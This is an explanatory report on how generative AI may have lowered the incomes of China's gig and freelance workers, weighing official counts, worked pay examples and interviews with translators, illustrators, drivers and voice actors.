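# AI and the incomes of gig and freelance workers in China

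## What was reported, and who are China's gig and freelance workers?

More than 200 million people in China do paid work without a standard full-time labour contract. Some drive for ride-hailing apps or deliver meals, some run market stalls, and some translate, draw, film or write code for clients who change from month to month. Chinese officials call all of this flexible employment. On 1 August 2026 the German technology magazine t3n (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that many people who work by commission have lost income since AI arrived. It also reported that, according to analysts, the government in Beijing has begun to reconsider after promoting AI for years.

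This report relies on t3n's summary of the Guardian's reporting, and the opening of t3n's article gives no figure for the lost income. It contrasts China with Germany, where t3n calls the fear of losing work to AI still theoretical. The worry about China existed before August. In June the news site Semafor, relaying the South China Morning Post, wrote that AI had made many of the country's flexible jobs precarious. That is a weaker claim than a fall in pay, and Semafor also gave no figure for lost income.

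### Flexible employment, platform work and freelancing

China's official category of "flexible employment" covers almost anyone who works more than one hour a week for pay without a standard full-time contract, according to *How China's growing gig economy has left a generation adrift*, a March 2026 cover story from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global, reprinted by The Business Times. *China to bolster flexible employment* (2020), from the State Council, China's cabinet, lists self-employed businesses, part-time jobs and emerging employment models. *北京市人力资源和社会保障局支持多渠道灵活就业实施办法*, the Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's rules on supporting flexible employment, defines workers in the newer models as people who find work through e-commerce, ride-hailing, meal-delivery or courier platforms but have no labour relationship with the companies behind them.

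Platform work is gig and freelance work done through apps. *China's Gig Economy Grows as Demographics Shift, Labor Market Tightens*, by Tang, describes how researchers at Jinan University and the recruitment site Zhaopin divide it into location-based work, which is tied to a particular place, such as driving and delivery, and cloud-based work, which is done online, such as livestreaming or selling knowledge services. One location-based worker, Bao Zhang, lost his job as a software tester and this year began driving for a ride-hailing app in Beijing, according to a Reuters story carried by the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The distinction between location-based and cloud-based work matters for any claim about AI, because software alone can produce a translation, but replacing a driver also requires a self-driving vehicle.

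A freelancer sells skilled work to different clients, either directly or through a platform. Li Shuai, a 33-year-old videographer in CNA's *Beyond the 'iron rice bowl'*, spent several years in photography and video production and built a network of clients before he left full-time employment in 2021. He describes his income as a zigzag.

Plenty of gig work is neither skilled freelancing nor app work. The Peking University economist Dandan Zhang estimates in *The Non-Negligible Trend of Gigification in Manufacturing* that there are around 40 million on-demand factory workers, or 31% of all manufacturing workers. t3n describes the people who have lost income as *auftragsbezogen*, roughly "by the order or commission", which fits the driver and the videographer but not the stall owner. The income claim therefore concerns only part of flexible employment, and the size of that part can't be determined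 from a total for the whole category.

### How the pay is made up

An employee on a monthly wage earns the same in a slow week as in a busy one. For a gig worker the sum is different:

take-home income = (pay per order × number of orders) − costs

A piece rate is pay per order, which may be a fare, a delivery fee or a price per thousand characters translated. If a platform takes a commission, the worker's rate is what remains. Workers often supply their own vehicle, phone or computer, and the commentator Li Zhide points out that platforms usually pay nothing for time spent waiting. Some people are paid by the day. Li Yun, a 2025 graduate whom Caixin Global interviewed, earned 100 yuan a day playing a dentist or a flight attendant at a children's career centre.

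Bao Zhang works from seven in the morning until nearly midnight and keeps about 6,000 yuan ($885) a month after vehicle rental and charging. Because he has to cover those costs, a cut in the rate per trip lowers his income by a larger percentage. Ride-hailing cars in Shenzhen completed about 13 orders a day in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Gig Economy Boom Cools, Widening a Blue-Collar Divide* (2026). Suppose a driver makes 13 trips a day on 26 days, keeps 30 yuan from each, and spends 4,000 yuan a month on the car. (The last two numbers are invented to give an income near Zhang's.) The 338 trips bring in 10,140 yuan and leave 6,140 after car costs. If the rate per trip drops by 10% and the car costs stay the same, the driver takes in 9,126 yuan and keeps 5,126, which is 16.5% less. To make up the difference, the driver needs about 38 more trips a month, before paying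 for the extra charging. An illustrator with a laptop has fewer such costs, so a rate cut lowers income by closer to the same percentage.

The amount of work can fall as well as the rates paid for it, and it varies with the season. Wen Yu, who photographs weddings and graduations, told Caixin Global that she can make more than 30,000 yuan in a peak month. A single month, good or bad, shouldn't be taken as typical of the year. People's Daily Online's *Does flexible employment equal intermittent unemployment?* (2026), a Global Times editorial, defends flexible work but warns against treating one good month as the year's average.

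Averages across people can be just as misleading. A 2024 study cited by The Business Times found that the top 0.25% of streamers took 90% of livestreaming income, while 93% earned less than 3,000 yuan a month. Because so few streamers earn most of the money, the average could rise in a year when most streamers earned less.

### How many people are there?

Official data on this workforce have long been sparse. The government's figure comes from a December 2025 report by Wu Xiuzhang, vice-minister of human resources and social security, to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature (summarised in China Daily's *New employment workers given greater legal protection*, 2025). The highest figures come from the China New Employment Forms Research Center, a think tank set up by Capital University of Economics and Business and an employment association (Guo, *China's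 Blue-Collar Wage Growth Beats White-Collar Pay for Sixth Year*, 2026).

| People in flexible employment | Period | Whose figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 million | December 2025 | Vice-minister Wu | China Daily |
| About 240 million | End of 2024 | Consumer Daily, a state-run newspaper | The Business Times |
| About 247 million | Third quarter of 2025 | National Bureau of Statistics | CNA |
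| 280 million | 2025 | China New Employment Forms Research Center | Guo |
| 320 million | 2026 (projection) | China New Employment Forms Research Center | Guo |

Wu's figure of "more than 200 million" is best read as a minimum. Li Zhide notes that the official benchmark of roughly 200 million dates from about 2021, so Wu's figure is consistent with the other rows. The corresponding shares, which Caixin Global calculates as 27% of China's 740 million workers and nearly 43% of its 470 million urban workers, are also minimums. The second share is valid only if every flexible worker has a job in a town or city.

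The figures of 280 and 320 million look less reliable. The research centre surveyed 28,450 people for its report on blue-collar work, but it took these totals from another source. Caixin Global traces them to a white paper by Fudan University and Linggong Daka, a platform that supplies companies with flexible staff and so has a commercial interest in the market looking large. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the centre's own figures for single trades. In 2025 the numbers of domestic workers, delivery riders and couriers rose, while the numbers of ride-hailing drivers, truck drivers and livestreamers fell. These six trades together have about 140 million workers, and the growth rates Caixin Global reports imply a net gain of little more than one million. Yet the centre's series, as Chinascope reports it, shows flexible employment growing by 40 million in the same year. Either other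 trades supplied nearly all of that growth, or the counting method changed.

Estimates of the number of gig workers differ partly because people come and go so fast that a count of everyone who did gig work at some point in a year will be far higher than a count for one week. An average of 22% of food-delivery riders left each month in 2025, according to Caixin Global. A survey team of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) questioned platform workers, livestreamers and others in new forms of employment in the city of Linyi, and found that 58.3% had been in the job for less than a year. Second jobs also make gig workers harder to count. One cleaner in his fifties told Reuters that he delivers food until ten at night for an extra 40 to 100 yuan a day.

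The count also depends on the definition. In a survey published in 2023, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions counted only people in "new forms of jobs", mostly jobs organised online, and found 84 million among 402 million workers, China Daily reported. That narrower group is closer to what most readers picture as the gig economy.

Guo and Caixin Global both describe the projected 320 million as over 40% of *urban* employment, but it would be 68% of the 470 million urban workers. The Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China's push for 'flexible work' masks surging unemployment* divides it by the whole workforce of 725 million and gets 44%, which is surely the share the centre meant. At the end of November 2026, IANS's *China's gig economy expands as jobs crisis deepens* (2026) still quoted the 320 million as a projection. It is safest to say that between a quarter and two fifths of China's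 workers were in flexible employment in 2025, most of them in trades that have little to do with drawing, translating or coding.

None of these people are unemployed, and the Global Times editorial is right to object to commentators who turned the totals into an unemployment rate of 40%. But the official unemployment rate, which has stayed around 5% to 6% for a decade, counts anyone who works even one hour a week as employed. An illustrator who loses most of her commissions but keeps a few is therefore not counted as unemployed. Gig incomes could fall a lot without changing the headline labour statistics, so evidence of a fall has to come from pay data, surveys and the workers themselves.

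### Who takes up this work, and why?

Li Yun trained as a teacher in Hubei province, where 120 graduates competed for two local teaching posts. She registered as unemployed, then took several short jobs, including one morning at a KFC that offered 10.5 yuan an hour after an unpaid trial. About 12.22 million people graduated from college in 2025, and in August of that year unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds not in education was 18.9%. More than 16% of people who graduated in 2020 and 2021 have done gig work.

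Older gig workers tend to come from construction and manufacturing. The property slump has eliminated construction jobs, and manufacturers have shed staff through automation and cost-cutting. Construction employed 13.8% of China's rural migrant workers in 2025, matching the record low, Caixin Global reports from official statistics. Many of these people become drivers or couriers through apps. Tang reports that people aged 46 and over made up 17.3% of applicants for location-based platform work in 2025, up 9.3 percentage points in one year. More than 70% of applicants for online work are under 30.

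Bao Zhang belongs to a third group, people who have lost office jobs. Yang Zhan, an anthropologist at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told Reuters that gig work has spread from rural migrants to the middle class and university graduates, and cited industrial upgrading and AI as reasons. Some people may therefore be looking for gig work because AI has already reduced hiring elsewhere. Zhang describes a weak job market, and Reuters does not attribute his dismissal to AI, so his case does not establish this.

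Some people choose flexible employment for its freedom, which is how the Global Times editorial presents it. Li Shuai likes being able to rest when he wants. Luo Yi, a 2024 graduate featured in The Business Times, turned down a sought-after job at a gaming company because ten-hour days at a desk during her internship had left her with back pain and numb hands. But CNA set out to interview people who had chosen this life, so its cases cannot show how common such people are. In ride-hailing, one of the largest platform trades, the research centre found in 2025 that 77% of drivers had started because they were unemployed.

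Employers have also contributed to the shift to gig work. Zhang Chenggang, the centre's director, told Caixin Global that companies now offer individual tasks instead of positions. At one large catering chain, all staff had standard contracts in 2021, but by 2024, 30% were gig workers. Nearly 29% of firms use flexible labour for professional roles such as finance, law and information technology.

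According to Tang's figures for 2025, job postings for location-based platform work rose by 28.9% and applicants by 19.3%. For cloud-based work, postings stayed roughly flat while applicants rose by 9.2%. More people were therefore competing for about the same amount of online work, which is also the work that generative AI can most easily do. This competition can lower pay even without AI, though AI may be one reason demand stayed flat.

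### Three claims inside one

t3n's sentence about income can fail in three different places, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that incomes have fallen, a study would need to compare what workers in the same trade earned after costs, and the hours they worked, over whole years before and after AI tools arrived. Pay moved in different directions across gig work. According to the research centre, delivery riders' average hourly earnings rose by 11% in 2025, to 37.3 yuan, while ride-hailing drivers' pay fell by 1.8%.

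For the claim to be true, AI must also have caused the fall in incomes. A fall "since AI arrived" could have other causes, because consumer demand was weak in the same years and many new workers were competing for jobs. Wen Yu attributed a difficult 2025 in photography to clients' smaller budgets.

For the claim to be true, this must also have happened to many people. One per cent of China's 200 million flexible workers is two million people, so "many" could be accurate even if the other 99 per cent were unaffected. The claim can be tested only if it specifies a trade and the share of workers in that trade who lost income.

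## How can AI lower a gig worker's income when nobody is dismissed?

A freelancer's client can stop ordering without notice, and a platform can lower a worker's fee without ending the contract. AI can therefore reduce take-home income by lowering the pay per order, the number of orders, or both. This could happen in five main ways, each of which would show up differently in the data.

| What happens | Pay per order | Orders per worker | What the data would show |
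|---|---|---|---|
| The client does the task with AI | Little direct change | Fall | Fewer job postings, and clients who stop buying |
| The client orders a cheaper task, such as correcting a machine translation | Falls | May hold steady or rise | Steady orders at a lower price per thousand characters |
| AI lets less skilled people do the work | Falls | Fall for established workers | More bids per job, and a smaller pay gap between experts and beginners |
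| People who lost salaried jobs turn to gig work | Falls | Fall | Applicants growing faster than orders |
| A machine takes the order | May fall later | Fall | Fewer orders for people while customers buy as much as before |

### Clients who need less from a person

A shop owner who once paid for product descriptions can now have a chatbot write them. The most direct evidence that clients do this comes from the United States. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to track firms that had bought work on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. More than half of them spent nothing there in the second quarter of 2025. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

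Some of that fall would have happened without AI. The sample contains only firms that were already buying in 2022, so firms could drop out but no new buyers could enter. Stevens therefore also compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The firms that had relied on freelancers most cut their freelance spending more, and for every dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. The three cents don't include the time their own staff spend on the task, but few freelancers could still win such a client back with a discount.

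Average pay per order can be misleading, because clients probably start by using AI to do the simplest work themselves. In an invented example, an illustrator has ten simple orders a month at 100 yuan each and five difficult ones at 300. If the simple orders disappear, her average pay per order rises from 167 to 300 yuan, but her monthly income falls from 2,500 to 1,500 yuan.

Other clients still hire someone, but for a smaller job. In *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), freelancers report that clients now generate routine work themselves and pay a person to check and correct it, for less than they once paid for the original. Translators call this post-editing, and clients price it at a discount to translation from scratch. It isn't always easier, because finding a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can take more care than translating the sentence afresh. If a platform lists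 translation and post-editing as separate services, its statistics may also not show the pay cut, because a translator who moves from one to the other can earn much less without either rate changing.

A client can also lower the price without changing the task. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh in 2025. When one of them, Israt Jahan, asks clients why they have offered her less, they answer that they could do the job with AI too. If she accepts, she earns less for the job whether or not that is true. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how a rate can fall but not how often it does.

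### More people competing for the same orders

Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, says almost anyone with AI tools can now do tasks that once required special training. She named software and multimedia as the clearest cases in *Laid off for a bot, China's workers face an AI jobs squeeze*, an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times in August 2026.

Whether AI lowers pay depends on which part of the job it takes over. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research finding that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers and lowers wages, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse. For example, satellite navigation allowed people to drive for hire without knowing the city. A tool that only formats subtitles, by contrast, leaves the subtitler with the hard part, which fewer people can do.

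AI also makes it harder for good freelancers to stand out. Employers on one freelance platform used to favour applicants who tailored their applications to the job, because the effort suggested a reliable worker. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that tailoring no longer signals reliability when applications are written with generative AI. In the paper's model of the market without such signals, less able workers win more of the jobs and wages fall. An experienced freelancer could therefore lose income even if clients posted as many jobs as before.

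Competition for jobs can increase even when the number of freelancers falls. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that after ChatGPT's release, fewer people offered work exposed to AI, but demand for that work fell even more, so the average job attracted more bids.

The remaining source of competition is people leaving salaried work. Wang Zhicheng, who wrote scripts for children's educational videos, resigned after the parent company laid off about half of the 13 scriptwriters, and set up a studio that makes picture books, the Los Angeles Times reports. Wang alone doesn't affect rates, but thousands of people making the same move would. Tang's 2025 figures for online platform work in China imply about 8% fewer postings per applicant than a year earlier, though they don't cover why the extra applicants came.

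He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, offer some evidence that AI has contributed to the squeeze on office workers. They analysed five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and compared neighbourhoods whose jobs had been more and less exposed to generative AI in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. After its release, wages fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. They attribute this to AI making skilled tasks easier and to educated workers crowding into the same districts. The estimate for 2024 alone was smaller and statistically uncertain, and the advertisements describe salaried jobs, so the 13% doesn't measure a fall in gig pay. Lower salaries could still affect freelancers, because those whose alternative is a lower-paid salaried job have less reason to refuse a low offer.

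### When a machine takes the whole order

Robotaxis compete with human drivers for trips and don't need drivers to check their work. The fare for a human driver's trip may stay the same at first, but the driver waits longer for the next one, usually without pay. If the robotaxi company also charges less, human drivers' fares may have to fall too.

Car costs magnify this loss just as they magnify a rate cut. If the driver in the earlier invented example loses one of his 13 trips a day, his trips fall by 7.7% and his take-home income by nearly 13%, ignoring the small saving on charging. But robotaxis are not the only possible reason drivers work longer hours for the same money. All five ride-hailing drivers whom Chatham House, a London policy institute, interviewed in 2024 said they were doing so, and the platforms had cut the subsidies they paid per order.

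### What can raise income

The simplest way AI can help freelancers is by speeding up their work. In an experiment Hasan cites, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. A freelancer paid by the piece who works that much faster earns two thirds more per hour, if prices hold and there are enough orders. One who bills by the hour gains nothing unless the rate or the number of clients goes up. But competitors and clients have the same tools. Sajjad Hossain, who moved from graphic design to academic writing, told Hasan that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down." His community of designers had an unwritten rule against charging less than five dollars for a logo, but people now charge one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva.

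Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, put the gain and the loss into one model. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, and *c* what the job costs a worker in time and effort without AI. The cost with AI is then (1 − *a*)*c*. The price is

p = S(a) − b × (total jobs supplied)

where S(a) stands for the size of the market and b for how quickly the price drops as workers supply more. S(a) shrinks as AI improves, because some clients start to do the work themselves. A small improvement in AI saves the worker *c* per unit of *a* and shrinks the market by the slope of S. Workers gain as long as the saving is larger. The authors assume that clients switch to AI faster and faster as it improves, so there is a point beyond which each further improvement hurts workers. They call it the inflection point.

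Solving the model shows that the price drops on both sides of that point. A lower rate therefore doesn't prove that workers are worse off, since the time they save may be worth more than the pay they lose. But the model holds the number of workers fixed, which leaves out newcomers and former employees who may compete for the orders, so it probably makes AI look better for freelancers than it is.

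A test of this idea on a global freelance platform used construction designers as the comparison group. After ChatGPT's release, translators took 9% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, while web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned more. The earnings figure includes months in which a translator took no jobs, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop came from lower rates and how much from fewer orders. The data end in October 2023, and the result for developers may not have lasted. By 2025, one of the developers Hasan interviewed had clients who built 60 to 70% of a software project with AI before hiring anyone.

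AI can also create tasks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, has found extra work helping to train a translation model, though it may be temporary. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and Upwork, found that hourly Upwork contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days than other contracts in the same field and month. The posted hourly rate was only about 1.5% higher, so the extra money came almost entirely from longer projects. The researchers suggest that clients attempt more when AI makes each step cheaper. Their data also show that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025.

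### Do lower prices bring enough extra orders?

When AI lowers prices, the effect on clients' total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount bought divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign. If a 10% lower price brings 5% more orders, the elasticity is 0.5 and clients spend less in total. If it brings 20% more orders, the elasticity is 2 and they spend more. A company with one contract to translate won't order a second translation because the first was cheap, but a publisher of online novels might well order translations of hundreds of titles that used to be too expensive to translate.

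A hypothetical translator earns 200 yuan per 1,000 characters and translates 60,000 characters a month. Her clients then switch to machine translation and pay her 80 yuan per 1,000 characters to correct it. To keep earning 12,000 yuan a month, she would have to correct 150,000 characters, two and a half times as many as she used to translate.

| | Yuan per 1,000 characters | Characters a month | Monthly income (yuan) |
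|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| Same volume | 80 | 60,000 | 4,800 |
| Double the volume | 80 | 120,000 | 9,600 |
| Old income restored | 80 | 150,000 | 12,000 |

If a translator's rate per character falls by 60%, she has to do 150% more work to earn the same income. Whether she can do that much depends on her speed. If she used to translate 500 characters an hour for 120 hours a month, she translated 60,000 characters a month and made 100 yuan an hour. She now has to correct 150,000 characters to earn the same monthly income. At 1,000 characters an hour, this takes her 150 hours, so she makes only 80 yuan an hour. She would have to correct 1,250 characters an hour to make 100 yuan an hour again.

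She also has to get the orders. If total demand doubled but the number of translators sharing it grew by half, each would have 80,000 characters a month and earn 6,400 yuan, little more than half the old income.

### Why unemployment figures miss the loss

The translator counts as employed in every row of that table because she works far more than the one hour a week that the official definition requires. Under the National Bureau of Statistics' 2022 survey form, an hour worked for pay counts even if the pay never arrives. Interviewers also count flexible workers as employed if they have an assignment in hand but did nothing on it that week, because they are treated as still having business income. A translator who gives up translating and delivers meals instead is also counted as employed.

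China's average wage doesn't capture the loss either. The bureau defines it as the total pay of people employed by work units divided by the average number of those people, so it leaves out freelancers who work for themselves.

The labour force survey could in principle do better. The 2022 form asked most workers outside farming what they had earned in the previous month, but those who had earned nothing could report their earnings from the most recent month with pay, so months without pay could be missing from the data. The bureau also reserved the pay data for internal use. The public outline of the 2025 survey no longer lists a question on pay, although the list is incomplete.

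The 2022 form also included a question about whether people wanted to work longer to earn more, which is probably the closest any official survey question came to detecting lost orders. Under the 2026 rules, the bureau publishes the unemployment rate and similar figures monthly, but other survey results only once a year. Even a monthly figure would miss some of the people affected, because a driver who already works until nearly midnight may well say he doesn't want more hours, however far his income has fallen.

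## What has happened to pay in translation, illustration, design and coding?

Official statistics miss most of this loss, so the evidence on freelance pay comes mainly from freelancers themselves. Du Qinchun, the part-time translator in Chengdu, told the Associated Press in August 2026 that pay across the translation industry is less than half what it was years ago, the Los Angeles Times reports. He gave no starting year, rate or figure for his own income, which may have fallen by much less because of his extra work training a translation model.

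Other freelancers have given exact rates and monthly incomes, but nearly every figure is one person's account. Compared with older survey data, several of these people were also unusually successful before AI arrived.

### What online freelancers earned in 2019

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed workers on ZBJ, EPWK and 680.com, three Chinese freelance websites where clients post tasks such as designing logos, building web pages and writing texts. *Online digital labour platforms in China* (Chen, 2021) analysed 1,071 valid responses. The workers were in their mid-twenties on average, 70% were men, and about half had a university degree. Design and photo editing was the main work for 24% of them, programming for 14%, and writing, editing or typing for 10%. Only 2%, about 21 people, mainly translated.

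For most of them this was a sideline. Some 79% got their main income elsewhere, and 22% were students.

| | Everyone | Platform work is the main income | Main income is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly earnings (yuan) | 373 | 599 | 310 |
| Paid hours a week | 15.6 | 24.6 | 13.2 |
| Unpaid hours a week | 8.3 | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| Median pay per hour, counting unpaid hours (yuan) | 12.62 | 12.70 | 12.60 |

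Even respondents whose main income came from the platforms made only about 2,600 yuan a month. Including unpaid time spent on things like looking for jobs, half of all respondents earned 12.62 yuan an hour or less, when Beijing's minimum hourly wage was 24 yuan.

Chen asked about a typical week, so the answers don't show how much income varied from month to month, but they do show how uncertain each order was. Almost a third of respondents usually got work by submitting an application or proposal and waiting for the client to choose, sometimes in a contest. On EPWK, the losers of a contest shared 10% of the prize money. More than four in five respondents wanted more platform work, on average about ten hours more a week. One worker complained that well-paying jobs were "almost gone". Freelancers were saying this before generative AI existed, so the same complaint in 2026 is weak evidence that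 AI is to blame unless it comes with a rate or an order count.

The ILO recruited people by posting the questionnaire as a 20-yuan task, so the sample was not random and favoured those who fill in questionnaires for money. The published earnings are also not split by trade. The survey indicates how little most online freelancers earned, but it can't serve as a baseline for a translator's or a programmer's rate.

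### Translators

The most detailed rates come from interviews with four translators in *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), which the Chinese business site Huxiu ran in July. Anna, 38, runs a small translation company. Pan Ting, 29, translates patents as a second job. Xia Tian works for a drug company and translates books and academic texts on the side. Tianyi trained as an interpreter and has mostly left the trade.

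| When | Kind of work | Yuan per 1,000 characters | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Anna's first orders | 70–90 | Anna |
| Mid-2010s | Anna's high-end orders | 350–500 | Anna |
| 2019 | Beginners' orders | 80–120 | Pan Ting |
| 2026 | What most clients will pay | 150–200 or less | Anna |
| 2026 | Low-end orders | 30–40 | Pan Ting |
| 2026 | Patents for direct clients | 200 | Pan Ting |
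| 2026 | The lowest rate he accepts | 250 | Xia Tian |

Anna compares the best orders of one period with the ordinary orders of another. The midpoint of what most clients pay now is 59% below the midpoint of her high-end range, which fits Du's "more than half", but it is still about twice what she got as a beginner. Pan Ting's two rates are more comparable because both are for low-end work. They imply a fall of between half and three quarters since 2019, though some of today's cheapest orders are probably for correcting machine output.

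Pan Ting also says that from 2024 the agencies she worked with lowered their rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time and stopped paying for repeated characters. Not paying for repeats can reduce a translator's income more than the rate cut does. For example, if 15% of the characters in a 10,000-character patent are repeats and the agency cuts its rate from 100 yuan per 1,000 characters to 90, the translator's pay falls from 1,000 yuan to 765. That is a drop of 23.5%, compared with 10% from the rate cut alone.

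Her best years were 2023 and 2024, when translation brought in more than 10,000 yuan a month on top of her salary, so her translation income did not start falling when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. She suspects that clients cite AI to get a lower price whether or not it does the job well. Hasan's interviewees in Bangladesh reported something similar.

Interpreters' pay has fallen for entry-level work and risen for some specialists. Small and medium-sized meetings now often use AI subtitles, and Anna, who specialises in medical interpreting, estimates that AI has removed at least 20% of all interpreting orders, though this is one person's guess. Trade-fair interpreting, where beginners used to practise, now pays 300 to 500 yuan for a full day, whereas in 2019 Tianyi could get as much as 200 yuan an hour while still a student. Anna's own rate has risen from 3,500 yuan a day in the 2010s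 to between 4,500 and 5,000 through agencies and as much as 8,000 from direct clients. Medical clients still need someone who can handle live questions and keep information confidential.

Her company's yearly income was 700,000–800,000 yuan before the pandemic and 300,000–400,000 during it, and has stayed at 600,000–700,000 since 2023. It fell most when conferences stopped in 2020, well before generative AI could have caused the drop.

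Xia Tian is doing well too. He translates 500,000 to 600,000 characters a year and earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan from it, on top of his salary. He finds clients through his own social media account, so he pays no agency. But in 2023 he took a stake in a translation company with ten core staff and more than a hundred part-timers. The company lost money throughout, and he was getting more orders privately than the whole firm.

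A fifth translator, Martin Ros, a Swiss citizen in Beijing, lost his salaried job translating games into German in September 2026, after nine and a half years at Kunlun Tech. In dnoticias.pt's *IA ganha terreno nas empresas chinesas e deixa trabalhadores para trás*, a story from the Portuguese news agency Lusa, he says his outside jobs have disappeared completely and the pay on offer is falling. Some of his former colleagues still work for the company remotely, for less money.

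*更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (Xinhua, 2026) summarises the Translators Association of China's annual report. In 2025, clients received more than 66% of projects as machine translation, either uncorrected or corrected by a person. The industry had 6.87 million workers and an output of 70.1 billion yuan, or about 10,200 yuan per worker for the year. Most of those people must therefore translate only occasionally or work inside organisations that don't sell translations, so the average is of very little use for judging how someone who makes a living from translation is doing. The association also reports that AI is clearly replacing junior positions, which matches what Anna and Tianyi say about beginners.

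In salaried hiring, by contrast, demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 but was recovering by 2026, according to Zhaopin, as cited by Sangdan Baimu and Tang in *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*. The new jobs also involve receiving clients and negotiating, so they offer little to a freelancer paid by the character.

### Illustrators and designers

Reports of Chinese game companies replacing illustrators with image generators go back to 2023. The same pressure has since spread to comics and advertising and has continued in games, where several digital artists left Kunlun some months before Ros did. An illustrator in Beijing told Lusa that two or three people can now do projects that once took ten. Seven or eight people can therefore lose work on an order even if the rate stays the same.

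An illustrator to whom Sangdan Baimu and Tang give the pseudonym Zhu Zijian took up AI tools, as freelancers are often told to do, and worked faster. His clients then asked for shorter deadlines and lower fees, his total income fell, and he eventually lost his job as well. He gives no amounts, but the gain from his faster work evidently went to his clients.

The highest fees reported here went to leading illustrators in advertising. In *“头部也有焦虑”，第一批用AI的设计师开始找新出路* (刘, 2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai, a digital artist who goes by Tudou_man recalls that they could once charge 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for a single picture, and says that few can now. Long Jieqi, who has worked in advertising for 37 years, says clients' project budgets shrink every year because they see no reason to pay the old price for something AI makes cheaply, and that their marketing budgets are shrinking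 anyway. Neither man gives the price of an ordinary commission, such as a book cover or a shop's poster, which is what most freelance illustrators sell.

Tudou_man himself gained from AI. He adopted it early and has made AI-based work for nearly 40 premium brands. But he says the advantage is wearing off because everybody now has the same tools and clients won't pay twice for the same effect. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports a similar trend worldwide on Upwork, where contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average pay per contract fell by 13%. Total pay for this work therefore rose by about 65%, though how much of it reached each freelancer depends on how many newcomers shared it.

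The comic artist Zhu Gengfu lost his regular work to AI and still earns as much as before, but the work is much heavier, he told 张 (2026) in *一位漫画家的AI对抗赛*, an interview for the Economic Observer. For about ten years he earned more than 50,000 yuan a month from regular contributions to an animation studio in Hangzhou. Early in 2026 the studio switched to AI-made comic dramas and shrank from more than 200 people to about 50, and he was among those who had to leave. He now publishes independently and draws signed pictures for fans at events for 58 yuan each, so he has to draw about 172 to earn 10,000 yuan. His pay for contributions has dropped, but the drawings bring his income back to its earlier level and sometimes above it.

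He also had an audience to sell to. Before AI, he earned about 19 times the 2019 average of 2,600 yuan for people in Chen's study whose main income came from freelancing, so his experience is weak evidence about illustrators without a following.

The one pay comparison for salaried designers concerns Li Meng, also a pseudonym, who lost her job as a visual designer after eight years at an internet healthcare company. Employers that used to offer about 10,000 yuan a month now offered her 5,000 to 8,000 for a job that combined design with video editing, social media and AI image generation. They also wanted work that used to take ten days done in five.

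### Copywriters and voice actors

Figures on copywriters' pay are scarce. Shu Chen, who built a business on copywriting and social media content, stopped updating a large account at the start of 2026 and began selling courses on how to make money from content. Yicai reports that the new business has reached 67% of the old one's peak revenue. That figure covers one company's revenue from teaching, so it doesn't measure what clients pay for advertising copy.

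Voice actors' pay is better documented, and they face an additional problem because AI can copy a particular person's voice, which can then be sold in competition with its owner. Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old in Xuzhou who narrates short videos, started around 2020 at 2 or 3 yuan per hundred characters, and his rate rose to about 10, according to 赖 and 张 (2026), in *AI“偷”走我的声音*, a feature in the Yangcheng Evening News. In late 2023 a friend sent him a video that used a clone of his voice. At his peak he made nearly 20,000 yuan a month. His income in a recent month was less than a quarter of what it used to be, he told 黄 (2026), in *配音员被AI“偷走”声音之后*, a China Youth Daily report. On one day he had ten minutes of work, about 2,000 characters, worth 200 yuan at his usual rate.

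Shen seems to have lost income almost entirely because he gets fewer orders. A few regular clients still hire him, new ones rarely appear, and neither newspaper mentions a cut in his rate. The clone's price helps explain this. One buyer paid 688 yuan for lifetime use of software that reads any text in Shen's voice. The same money would buy about 6,900 characters of recording from Shen himself, which he could finish in a morning on a busy day.

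Other voice actors also describe a fall in work, but their accounts don't establish its size. Zhang Jiaming, who voiced a popular character in the animated film *Ne Zha 2*, says clients ended five commercial projects because AI was cheaper, according to *親媽都聽不出…「太乙真人」配音員聲音遭AI盜用 數量超700例*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A second article on the site, *AI太發達仿冒聲音 大陸配音員生計遭衝擊*, puts the number of cancelled contracts at three. It also quotes Zhang Xiaomai, a veteran voice actor, who says many colleagues' orders have dropped steeply and some have gone into food delivery or estate agency, but he gives no figures. Shen belongs to an online group of more than 400 voice actors who also struggle to prove that a cloned voice is theirs, but nobody has published a survey of what its members earn.

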